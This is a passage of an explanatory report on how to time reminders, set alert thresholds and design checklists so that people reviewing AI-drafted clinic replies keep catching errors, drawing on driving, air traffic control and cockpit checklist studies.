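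These reminders were only partly periodic. They repeated for as long as a driver did not turn the wheel, but a driver could prevent them by turning it slightly. The trigger was also a poor measure of attention, since the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel in 52% of the first-stage reminders with usable video.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, 98% of which stopped at the first stage. Their behaviour changed over the month.

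| Estimate | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Time to put a hand on the wheel, if both were off | 2.77 seconds | 2.81 seconds |

The drivers got quicker at ending reminders and let fewer of them escalate, but drivers with both hands off the wheel took just as long to put one back as before. Once the reminder ended, they took their hands away again about a second sooner than in the first week. Over the month, the share of time spent looking away from both the road and the display rose by 9 percentage points in the period from ten seconds before a first-stage reminder to ten seconds after it. The share spent on things unrelated to driving also rose by 9 points.

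Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do something else before the warnings became serious. Only the last stage of the warnings had a real consequence, and drivers learned to avoid it. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although one driver accounted for 12 of the month's 16.

Reminders train people to do whatever dismisses them. Drivers ended two thirds of the reminders by nudging the wheel and another 14% by turning a dial on it. In about 3% of cases they moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body. They could do all of this without looking at the road. In the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that drivers trained to equate attention with nudging the wheel will do just that.

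A reviewer who can dismiss a banner by clicking "OK" would learn to click it automatically. The desk's records might then show faster responses and fewer escalations, as Autopilot's did, even as she read less of each draft. Response time to a reminder is therefore a poor measure of whether it works.

The study had no group without reminders, so it can't show whether the reminders made drivers less attentive or slowed a decline that would have happened anyway. Some decline seems to come with getting used to the system. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten people driving Volvos with a similar system were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start.

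A later Volvo study covered 29 drivers, some of whom drove after the company had updated both the steering and the attention reminders. Unlike the earlier drivers, this group was no more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first, but it was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had also begun recruiting people who drove more on highways, and IIHS reports that they couldn't say whether the updates explained the difference from the earlier drivers.

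### Notices that never go away

Many AI tools permanently display a line such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes". The line takes almost no effort to add and needs no schedule, but if people stop noticing constant signals, they will probably stop noticing this reminder first.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, by Kıyak and colleagues, the standard warning did not change how medical students took ChatGPT's advice on diagnoses. In another, interventions focused on sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. A reviewer can similarly agree that the AI makes mistakes and still approve a particular mistake.

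Notes about where a system tends to fail look more promising. Cabrera and colleagues described an AI's typical failures to people working in three different domains, which helped them detect errors and judge when to rely on the system. Blanchard and colleagues caution that evidence of this kind is still limited. On the review desk, "Drafts sometimes miss urgent symptoms" would probably be more useful than "AI can make mistakes".

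*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) presents disclaimers more favorably. It groups them with extra clicks as friction that can slow people down at critical decision points and so reduce their reliance on AI. Placement may explain some of the disagreement, since a notice that appears when a reviewer is about to approve an output interrupts her, while a permanent line at the bottom of the screen doesn't. None of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed compares a permanent notice with the same notice shown at intervals, so it is plausible but unproven that intermittent reminders work better.

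### How often a reminder would have to come

The right interval depends on how long a reminder's effect lasts, which nobody has measured for people who review AI output. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reminder raises a reviewer's catch rate to 17%, and the rate then falls back towards 5%, with the remaining gap halving every 10 drafts. The rate would be 11% after 10 drafts and 8% after 20. The 17% and 5% are the early-session and late-session rates of Anthropic's testers, but the example assumes that a reminder can restore the early rate and that the gap halves every 10 drafts.

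After n drafts, the catch rate in per cent is 5 + 12 × 2^(−n/10). Its average over a gap of N drafts between reminders is

5 + 12 × [10 / (N ln 2)] × [1 − 2^(−N/10)].

The table applies this to a shift of 200 drafts, 4 of them wrong, and assumes that the reviewer starts the shift at 17%.

| Reminder after every | Reminders per shift | Average catch rate | Wrong drafts caught, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
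| 5 drafts | 39 | 15.1% | 0.61 |
| 10 drafts | 19 | 13.7% | 0.55 |
| 25 drafts | 7 | 10.7% | 0.43 |
| 50 drafts | 3 | 8.4% | 0.33 |
| No reminders | 0 | 5.9% | 0.23 |

Reminding reviewers every 10 drafts instead of every 50 adds 16 reminders a shift and helps them catch one more wrong draft about every five shifts. If each banner takes a few seconds to read, the extra time hardly matters. But this calculation leaves out habituation, which would probably weaken the most frequent reminders most. If reminders every 10 drafts eventually raised the rate only to 11%, the average would drop to 9.3%, little better than with fully effective reminders every 50.

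The average depends only on the ratio of the interval between reminders to the half-life, so the half-life matters as much as the schedule. If the effect halved every 50 drafts, a reminder every 50 would give an average of 13.7%. If it halved every two drafts, a reminder every 10 would give 8.4%. Extra checking after an early error faded within minutes in the driving simulator but lasted two hours in the spacecraft simulator, so the effect of a reminder could also be brief or long-lasting.

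Even with a reminder every five drafts, the reviewer in this example would miss more than three of the four wrong drafts.

### Choosing the moment

**Time or item count.** Software can show a reminder after a set time or after a set number of drafts. For a reviewer who checks 200 drafts in eight hours, a reminder every 24 minutes comes as often as one every ten drafts. If she speeds up and approves a draft a minute, the timed reminder comes only after 24 drafts, while the other still comes after ten. Counting is better for short, similar items because it gives more reminders when she is rushing. It works badly for long ones, since a lawyer might spend a whole afternoon on three contracts and never reach the tenth. Where items vary a lot in length, software could use both limits and show the reminder at whichever comes first.

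**Fixed or varied intervals.** Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work in which people learned the timing of a car's reminders after fairly brief exposure. A reviewer who knows that a banner appears on every tenth draft might read that draft carefully and skim the nine before it. Varying the gap makes the banner harder to predict. In the example above, gaps chosen at random between 6 and 14 drafts would give an average catch rate of 13.5%, compared with 13.7% for a fixed gap of 10. Gracey and colleagues used random timing, as did O'Connor and colleagues, but neither team compared it with a fixed schedule.

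**Reminders are safer between drafts than in the middle of one.** In the ten seconds before a first-stage Autopilot reminder, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time. While it was showing, they did so 56% of the time, mostly because they looked at the display instead. A banner that pops up while a reviewer is comparing a dose with the record could likewise pull her eyes away from the comparison. If Manly and colleagues are right that a cue works by interrupting automatic responses, a reminder at the end of a draft would still work, because it would interrupt the routine of giving one approval after another. Lunch and the change from one type of message to another are also good times for a reminder, since the reviewer's routine has already stopped.

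**After an early error.** The count to the next reminder should restart when the reviewer catches an error or hears about one. If she catches a wrong dose at draft 19, the next reminder should come between drafts 24 and 29, five to ten drafts later as suggested earlier. The usual gaps can follow.

A reminder that mentions only the dose could narrow the reviewer's search, because people who learn of one kind of error may look no harder for other kinds. A safer version would name the error and then restate the whole task: "A draft this morning gave the wrong dose. Check every reply against the patient's message and record, including for anything it leaves out."

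## Choosing what should trigger an alert

If 4 of 200 drafts are wrong, a periodic reminder shown on a random draft lands on a wrong one 2% of the time. An alert can do better if its trigger tends to occur alongside mistakes. Designers can look for such a trigger in the item, the situation or the reviewer.

| Trigger | Examples | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The AI reports low confidence, or the draft names a medicine that is not in the patient's record | This draft is more likely than most to be wrong |
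| Situation | The clinic has just started handling a new type of message, or a colleague has just confirmed an error | Drafts like this one are more likely to be wrong for a while |
| Reviewer | She approves drafts within seconds, goes a long time without rejecting one, or says she trusts the AI highly | A wrong draft is more likely to get past her |

### What an alert tells the reviewer

Suppose the clinic's software scores each draft for signs of error and shows an alert when the score passes a threshold. The detector's sensitivity is the share of wrong drafts that it flags, which is H in signal detection theory. (Psychologists also use "sensitivity" for d′, a different quantity.) Its specificity is the share of correct drafts that it does not flag, or 1 − F.

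With a low threshold (a broad setting), the detector might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In an average shift, it would then flag 3.6 of the 4 wrong drafts and 19.6 of the 196 correct ones. With a high threshold (a narrow setting), it might have 60% sensitivity and 99% specificity.

| Per shift of 200 drafts, 4 of them wrong | Broad setting | Narrow setting |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 23.2 | 4.4 |
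| Wrong drafts flagged | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Positive predictive value | 16% | 55% |
| Wrong drafts left unflagged | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Chance that an unflagged draft is wrong | 1 in 442 | 1 in 122 |

The detector tells wrong drafts from correct ones equally well in both columns (d′ is about 2.6), and only the threshold differs. Raising the threshold makes each alert three times as likely to be correct, but 1.2 more wrong drafts per shift get no warning.

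A 90% accurate detector produces mostly false alerts because correct drafts outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. The odds that a flagged draft is wrong equal the odds before the alert multiplied by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). That multiplier is 9 for the broad setting, which raises the odds from 1:49 to 9:49, and 60 for the narrow one, which raises them to 60:49.

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, noted that warnings of dangerous conditions often have a low predictive value even when the detector is very sensitive and its threshold very strict. Predictive value also falls when the AI improves, because errors become rarer. If only 1 draft in 200 were wrong, the broad setting's predictive value would drop to 4% and the narrow setting's to 23%, although the detector would be no worse. A clinic that installs a better drafting model therefore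 needs to review its alert thresholds.

### Setting the threshold by cost

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on language models that check other AI systems' work, treats the threshold as a decision about expected cost, which is the cost of a miss times the miss rate plus the cost of a false alarm times the false-alarm rate. Using rates works in the paper's example because it has equal numbers of correct and flawed items. Where errors are rare, the calculation has to use the numbers of misses and false alarms instead.

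Let M be the harm from leaving a wrong draft unflagged and F the harm from a false alert. The total harm per shift is 0.4M + 19.6F with the broad setting and 1.6M + 1.96F with the narrow one. These are equal when M is about 14.7 times F, so if a false alert takes two minutes to check, the broad setting is better when an unflagged error does more harm than losing about half an hour of work. A missed blood clot does far more harm than that and a clumsy greeting far less, so it makes sense to set a separate threshold for each kind of error.

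The general rule is to flag a draft when the expected cost of staying silent exceeds the expected cost of a false alert. If p is the probability that the draft is wrong, that means flagging it when pM > (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alert, the threshold for an alert is a 2% chance of error, and the software should flag every draft that looks worse than average.

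Figures in *Beyond Accuracy* also show how much the share of flawed items matters. The researchers had language models check work with and without a detailed record of the steps behind it. The detailed record cut the miss rate from 1.4% to zero but raised the false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. For 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 2% of the items were flawed, the same rates would mean about 735 extra false alarms for each miss avoided.

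### Compliance and reliance

The cost rule assumes that the reviewer acts on every alert and that nobody looks at the drafts without one. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* treats these as separate responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting when a warning appears, and reliance is not taking precautions when none appears.

In principle, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value, and reliance on the negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged items that are fine. On the review desk, the negative predictive value is 99.8% with the broad setting and 99.2% with the narrow one. These figures are high largely because 98% of drafts are fine to begin with.

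Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested whether people keep the two responses apart. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images that stayed up for two seconds. In some blocks a red or green cue came first, to indicate that the digit was present or absent. The researchers measured how far each cue moved a student's criterion, c, from its position in the blocks without cues:

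compliance = c(no cues) − c(red cue)

reliance = c(green cue) − c(no cues).

Students complied with red cues to about the same degree whether green cues were right 75% or 95% of the time. But their reliance on green cues depended on how accurate the red cues were. They relied on green cues when red cues were right 95% of the time, but not at all when red cues were right only 75% of the time, even though the green cues were right 90% of the time. False alarms had reduced their trust in green cues as well as red ones.

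Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had found a similar pattern with a harder pair of tasks. They asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while working out whether the value on a gauge had left a permitted range. The gauge failed in half of 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an aid that spoke when it detected a failure. One aid was perfect. Another announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. The third never gave a false alarm but announced only 8 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

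| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to report a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a true alarm | – | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Both imperfect aids were right in 48 of the 80 trials, but the one that gave false alarms did more harm than the one that missed failures. Students whose aid gave false alarms did worse on the gauge than students with no aid. They took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first, and they still went along with 35% of the false alarms. Students whose aid missed failures overlooked only 5% of the failures it didn't flag, so they were evidently watching the gauge themselves.

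The false-alarm group also steered worse than the perfect-aid group while the aid was silent, even though the aid was never wrong when silent. Needless looks at a gauge are a waste for someone who has to steer, but a reviewer is supposed to read the unflagged drafts, so some distrust of silence would help her. The slow and doubtful response to true alarms would still hurt her.

These results come from groups of about eight students, and the gauge failed far more often than an AI draft does. But the aid with false alarms had a predictive value of 56%, almost the same as that of the narrow setting on the review desk. A detector whose alarms are right more than half the time can still leave people worse off than no detector.

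### Responding to some alerts and not others

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding manual task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering roughly half the alarms when half were true. The other 10% tended to answer all of the alarms or none.

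Matching, or checking alerts only as often as they tend to be true, is a poor strategy unless the person can tell which ones are true. If alerts with a predictive value of 55% are worth checking, she should check them all, because checking a random 55% gives up nearly half of the benefit. If they aren't worth checking, she should ignore them all.

Matching can also reverse the choice of threshold. Suppose a thorough check always finds the error and ordinary reading finds a third of errors, as it did for the physicians in Biro's study. Suppose also that a skimming reviewer catches 5%, the rate for Anthropic's testers late in their sessions. With no alerts, a reviewer who reads every draft in the ordinary way catches 1.3 of the 4 wrong ones.

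| Wrong drafts caught, out of 4 | Broad setting | Narrow setting |
|---|---|---|
| She checks every flagged draft thoroughly and reads the rest as usual | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| She checks flagged drafts in proportion to the predictive value and reads the rest as usual | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| She checks flagged drafts in proportion to the predictive value and skims the rest | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The broad setting is better only if she keeps taking its alerts seriously. If alerts also lead her to skim everything else, the broad setting is worse than no alerts, and the narrow one barely helps. The model is crude, and it extrapolates the students' behaviour to alerts that are right 16% of the time, when the least reliable alarms that Bliss and colleagues used were true 25% of the time. Still, the reviewer's habits affect the result more than the threshold does.

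Experienced professionals do not always behave like these students. The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond to true alerts late or not at all after many false ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues looked for it in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), using radar records of 497 alerts at five American air traffic control facilities. Each alert warned that two aircraft might come too close, and 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore true ones more often or respond to them later, and their aircraft did not lose safe separation more often.

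The records also suggest why. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded, so they were already following the conflict, and the alert only confirmed what they knew. A reviewer who opens draft 140 has not been following it, so the alert may be her only sign of trouble, which makes her situation more like the students'. The study also compares only five facilities, whose controllers may have differed in other ways.

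Some alerting systems do much worse than 47%. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low were nuisances at en route facilities. In one West African airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The reassuring result from the five facilities is little evidence about the effects of rates like these.

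### Errors that carry no alert

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In one version, people review only the cases that an AI flags, and in the other they also do ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. When the researchers lowered the AI's detection rate from 80% to 60%, 17 jurisdictions met the target with the AI's flags alone and 25 met it with combined review. Raising the detection rate to 100% still did not expose the types of error that the AI could not detect.

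In combined review, flagged cases got no ordinary review afterwards, so when a person looked at a flag and failed to correct the error, nobody looked again. The review desk has the same weakness if a reviewer treats a flagged draft as finished once she has dealt with the alert, because a draft flagged for a wrong dose may also omit an urgent symptom.

Unflagged errors may also be harder to spot than flagged ones. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, studied errors by four commercial face recognition algorithms. They showed 801 untrained volunteers 12 pairs of faces each and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Nine of the pairs showed different people whom an algorithm had scored as similar enough to match at a low, medium or high security setting. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's decision.

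They caught some of the false matches, but were less likely to catch those that had passed the stricter settings. A strict setting makes fewer false matches, and the ones it makes are pairs that look alike to people too. If the same is true of AI drafts, the reviewer's catch rate on unflagged errors is below the one third in the table, because a detector tends to miss the most plausible mistakes.

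An alert protects best when its trigger can fail independently of the AI it monitors. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability* (2025) examined simulated air traffic control with a more advanced aid and a simpler one working together. It concludes that the pair could help when the advanced aid fails and the simple one keeps working, but could do harm when both fail. An alert based on the drafting model's own rating of its draft is likely to fail when the draft is wrong, but a lookup in the clinic's list of medicines is not.

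### Low confidence and failed checks

Low confidence is the most obvious trigger for an alert on an individual item, and it can work. *Sem-Detect* (2026) describes a tool that classifies peer reviews of scientific papers as written by a person, written by AI or polished by AI. Its confidence averages 0.91 when it is right and 0.72 when it is wrong. If it sends every review with a confidence below 0.80 to a person, it handles the other 79% by itself with 94.7% accuracy. Out of 1,000 reviews, people would read 210, and about 42 of the rest would be misclassified without anyone checking them.

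Choosing a trigger is harder for language models that write free text. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, reviews research showing that a model's confidence score may be of little use for predicting its failures. Comparisons between scores can change with how researchers measure them, even when the answers stay the same. A score may also rank answers well but offer few thresholds to choose from. If a model reports 95% confidence in nearly every draft, a designer must choose between alerts on almost none of the drafts and alerts on almost all of them.

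A clinic can test a confidence trigger on old drafts whose errors it already knows, but it needs many of them. A thousand drafts with a 2% error rate contain only 20 wrong ones, and if the trigger flags 12 of those, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%.

Automatic checks don't rely on the model to assess its own output. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a document-processing system that tries to trace each extracted value to the source document. If it can't trace the key values, it sends the document to a person. At the review desk, a similar check could compare every medicine and dose in a draft with the patient's record, though it would usually miss omissions.

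*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) proposes two thresholds instead of one. Software accepts the cases it is confident about, rejects the clear failures and sends the uncertain cases to people. A clinic that wants a person to read every reply could adapt this by sending the worst drafts back to be rewritten before review and showing an alert on the uncertain ones. The reviewer would then see fewer errors and fewer alerts.

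The evidence conflicts on whether to show her the confidence score itself. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested 131 students who chose between vehicles for a series of missions, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half of them also saw a label saying the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90% and 60%. When the label was "somewhat", students rejected more of the right advice as well as more of the wrong advice. They were no better at telling the two apart, and overall they did no better than students who saw no label.

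*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) reports that in a study of diabetes meal planning, the 18 people who saw confidence levels became significantly more accurate. But each person had already answered every question twice before the confidence level appeared, once alone and once with the AI's answer, so some of the gain may have come from considering the question again.

How often low-confidence items are wrong probably matters more than the label. The 2024 paper describes an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots got advice on icing. Confidence information made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but low-confidence advice in that study was right only 25% of the time, so disagreeing with it was a good rule. Drafts that trigger the broad setting are right 84% of the time. A reviewer who rejected them all would throw out about 20 good drafts a shift, so the alert should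 show her what to check, such as "dose differs from record", and let her decide whether to reject the draft.

### New kinds of work and recent errors

Situation triggers pick out drafts that are more likely to be wrong, before any detector checks them. Suppose the clinic starts using the AI for messages about children's medicines and 10% of those drafts are wrong. The odds of an error are then 1 to 9, and an alert from the broad setting raises them to 9 to 9. That alert is therefore right half of the time, compared with 16% of the time on ordinary drafts. An alert from the narrow setting is right 87% of the time. A threshold that would produce too many false alerts across the whole queue can therefore be reasonable for one kind of draft.

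People use advance notice that a system is about to become less reliable, but it doesn't protect them when they have been led to expect reliability. In an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, described in the 2024 paper, participants learned before each block of decisions how reliable the automated adviser would be. Showing the adviser's reasoning helped them reject bad advice in the less reliable blocks but not in the highly reliable ones, perhaps because they did not look at the reasoning closely there. A notice such as "new message type, expect more errors" may work for those messages but make the rest look safer than they are.

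An early error is a situation trigger only if its cause persists. If mistakes occur at random, an error in draft 12 doesn't make one in draft 13 more likely. A misspelled medicine may be a random error, but an AI that gives out-of-date vaccination advice once will probably repeat it in every reply on the subject. The person who confirms an error should therefore ask whether similar drafts would share it, and set the trigger accordingly.

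Suppose the AI gets a dose wrong in draft 12, and 10% of drafts that mention a dose will be wrong until someone fixes the cause. If 30 of the remaining drafts mention one, 3 of them will be wrong. On average, the broad setting would flag 2.7 of the 3 and raise 2.7 false alerts, while the narrow setting would flag 1.8 and raise 0.3. Lowering the threshold to the broad setting for those 30 drafts would catch almost one more error but add two or three false alerts. The alert should still prompt a check of the whole draft, not just the dose.

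### Haste, long runs and high trust

Reviewer triggers respond to signs that a person has stopped checking. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work on how thoroughly people read, edit or verify a model's output. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests that heavy use combined with little verification, such as few clicks on sources, may be a warning sign. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who oversee AI agents stop paying close attention to what they approve.

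Review time is easy to measure, but the limit that triggers an alert needs adjusting for length. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a 20-word appointment confirmation takes five seconds and a 120-word reply about medicines takes thirty. A fixed limit of ten seconds would alert a reviewer who read the confirmation properly and let her skim the reply. Even a well-adjusted limit detects only haste, so it would have missed the students in the spacecraft experiment who looked at the gauges without taking in the readings.

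A long run of approvals is weak evidence that a reviewer has stopped paying attention. If each draft has a 2% chance of being wrong, a perfect reviewer will go 50 drafts without a rejection 36% of the time, and 100 drafts 13% of the time. The run becomes hard to explain by luck only at about 150 drafts, which a perfect reviewer would reach less than 5% of the time. By then most of the shift is over, so run length is more useful to a supervisor looking at a week of work than as a live alert.

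All triggers based on the reviewer have a problem with predictive value. Haste makes a reviewer more likely to let a wrong draft through, but it doesn't make the draft wrong. If the software warns her after each quick approval, 98% of the drafts it sends her back to will be fine. To her, the warning has a predictive value of 2%, and she will probably learn to dismiss it.

### Alerts triggered by trust

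*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) is the most direct test of a reviewer trigger on people using AI. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and its confidence, made a final decision, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The participants were laypeople answering school science questions (30 in each experimental group) and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms (20 in each group). Most of the experiments used a simulated AI that was right 71% of the time, or 64% in a version that overstated its confidence.

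Srinivasan and Thomason looked at cases in which the AI disagreed with a person's first answer. Doctors switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis 26% of the time when their trust in the AI was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected the AI's correct diagnosis 68% of the time when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Part of each gap may come from differences between people, since the analysis pools everyone's decisions and more trusting doctors contribute more of the high-trust ones.

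The researchers then had the AI give one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong whenever a person rated their trust above 8. These counter-explanations reduced over-reliance in high-trust moments by 10% to 23% across the laypeople and the doctors, and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. Giving a counter-explanation every time helped less, and with the overconfident AI it left people with high trust worse off than no intervention. This is some of the best evidence that a prompt shown only under a certain condition can work better than the same prompt shown every time.

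A forced pause also reduced over-reliance. When trust was above 8, participants had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide. The test included only laypeople answering science questions, so it is not known whether the pause would help doctors. Counter-explanations, combined with supporting explanations at low trust, reduced over-reliance in high-trust moments from 56% to 42% among laypeople using a real language model, Llama 3.1.

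The conditions were more favorable than those of real review work in several ways. Participants committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas a reviewer starts from a finished draft. They also learned after every problem whether the AI had been right, so they could adjust their trust. And the AI was wrong in more than a quarter of the problems, so reasons to doubt it were often good ones. If 2% of drafts were wrong, 49 out of 50 counter-explanations would be arguments against a correct draft.

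The trigger also depended on people reporting their trust after each problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to replace these ratings with estimates based on who had been right and how confident the AI had been. They tested five methods on 900 interactions, and the estimates correlated only moderately with the ratings, at 0.25 to 0.51. The best method for detecting high-trust moments had an F1 score just under 0.5. F1 combines the share of those moments detected with the share of detections that were correct, and a perfect score is 1. An alert based on this method would miss many high-trust moments and appear at many other times.

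A clinic could instead ask its reviewers to rate their trust every 25 drafts, which would take a few seconds each time. But if trust lags behind checking, as it did for the drivers in the simulator, the rating would pass 8 too late.

### Combining triggers

Reviewer triggers may be most useful for deciding when to show an item alert. On an average shift the broad setting flags 23 drafts. If the reviewer takes her time over half of them, alerts on those add little, because she is already reading closely. The software could instead alert her only when she moves to approve a flagged draft faster than she could have read it. She would then see about 12 alerts instead of 23, each with the same 16% chance of being right, as long as she doesn't slow down mainly on the drafts that are wrong. The alerts would come when a wrong draft might otherwise go out. She also couldn't assume that a draft without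 an alert was safe, because she would know that the software doesn't show an alert for every draft it flags.

After an early error, the same software could lower the threshold for drafts that might share the error's cause and leave the rest at the narrow setting. It should keep the threshold lower until someone has corrected the cause or enough similar drafts have passed a full check. The number needed depends on the error rate. If 10% of the affected drafts were wrong, 28 in a row would be correct by luck only about 5% of the time.

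## Making a prompt require a real check: checklists and forced steps

Even an alert on the right draft doesn't help if the reviewer clears it without checking the draft, as the Tesla drivers cleared their reminders by nudging the wheel. Pilots and surgeons have long used prompts that require a response, and researchers have observed how people respond without doing the check.

### How a cockpit checklist works

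A cockpit checklist is a short list of settings that a crew confirms at a fixed point in a flight, such as before takeoff. *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990) describes two main ways to run one.

In **challenge and response**, or do-then-verify, the pilots first set the controls from memory, moving across the panels in a standard order called a flow. One pilot then reads an item from the card. The other looks at the control and says what state it is in, and the reader looks too. For the landing gear, the answer is "down, three green", meaning the lever is down and three green lights show that the wheels have locked.

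In the **read-and-do** method, or do-list, one pilot reads an item, and the other sets the control and announces the new setting before they go on to the next item. Airlines use it mostly for emergencies.

A challenge-and-response checklist protects against mistakes in two ways, since the crew checks work it has already done and two people look at each item. A read-and-do checklist doesn't include that check on earlier work, so if an interruption makes the crew skip an item, nothing later in the procedure brings them back to it. A reviewer of AI drafts is like the pilot who answers the challenges, since she verifies work that the AI has already done, but no second person watches whether she looks.

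When people use a checklist matters as much as how they use it. Pilots often tie a checklist to an event, such as getting permission to taxi or passing 18,000 feet on the way down, so that the event reminds them to start it. Degani and Wiener found that this was usually a personal habit rather than part of the official procedure.

### How crews answer without checking

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one American airline, without telling the crews what they were studying. On some night flights, pilots took out the checklist card but didn't turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card in its slot and recited the items from memory. Pilots often gave the correct answer as soon as they heard the question, especially during a busy approach to landing. Some crews read out several items in a row, then answered them all together.

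One reason was the length of the checklists. One airline's DC-9 checklists had 81 items between engine start and takeoff, and the plane made several short flights a day.

Degani and Wiener described these habits but did not count them. Twenty years later, Dismukes and Berman did, in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (2010). Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights from the cockpit at three airlines and recorded every departure from procedure he could see. Of the 899 deviations, 194 involved checklists, 391 monitoring the aircraft, and 314 flying and operating it. The checklist deviations have close equivalents at the 200-draft desk.

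| What the pilots did | Times | Equivalent in reviewing drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped the flow and worked straight from the checklist | 48 | Reading only for the points on the card |
| Answered without looking, before looking, or wrongly | 43 | Ticking "dose checked" without opening the record |
| Left out an item or gave an incomplete answer | 42 | Checking the medicine's name but not its dose |
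| Ran the checklist at a bad moment | 31 | Going through the card during a phone call |
| Recited the checklist from memory | 17 | Ticking the boxes in order without reading them |
| Failed to start the checklist | 13 | Approving a draft without opening the card |

A crew that skips the flow and goes straight to the checklist can miss problems, because the checklist covers only the most important items. At one airline, the flow during descent included a scan of the flight instruments for signs of failure, but the checklist did not, so crews that skipped the flow never did the scan. Similarly, a reviewer whose card lists medicine, dose and symptoms may stop noticing other errors in a draft.

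Dismukes and Berman note that one airline's checklists involved 197 spoken items and responses, so the error rate was probably well below 1%. In a sample of 31 flights, 89% of deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. The counts also depend on a single observer, and the pilots knew they were being watched.

The most useful finding for software design is that people noticed missing checklists far more often than badly done ones. Someone corrected 10 of the 13 failures to start a checklist, but only 1 of the 48 cases in which a crew skipped the flow. A badly done checklist is hard to notice because it sounds almost the same as a good one. Similarly, a log could show that a reviewer completed every card even if the reviewer did the checks badly.

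Some pilots who answered wrongly may have looked at the item they were asked about. One captain replied "On" when asked about an air supply that was off. Dismukes and Berman suggest that a pilot who has found a switch in the right position on hundreds of flights can glance at it and see the position he expects. They call this "looking without seeing". Manzey and colleagues used almost the same phrase for the students in the spacecraft simulation.

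Checklist procedures try to keep pilots from answering without checking by asking for a value. A pilot who must answer "Flaps?" with "Fifteen" has to read the number, but could say "Set" without reading it. Berman counted "set" as a deviation when the airline required the number.

### Northwest Airlines Flight 255

On August 16, 1987, Northwest Airlines Flight 255 crashed shortly after taking off from Detroit for Phoenix. According to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*, the crash killed all six crew members, 148 passengers and two people on the ground. One passenger, a four-year-old child, survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988) that the crew had not extended the flaps and slats, the panels on the rear and front edges of the wings that an airliner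 needs to climb safely at takeoff speed.

Two safeguards should have caught the omission. The taxi checklist included the flaps and slats, so completing it would have required the crew to check them before reaching the runway. If the crew still missed them, a warning system should have alerted them that the aircraft was not ready for takeoff.

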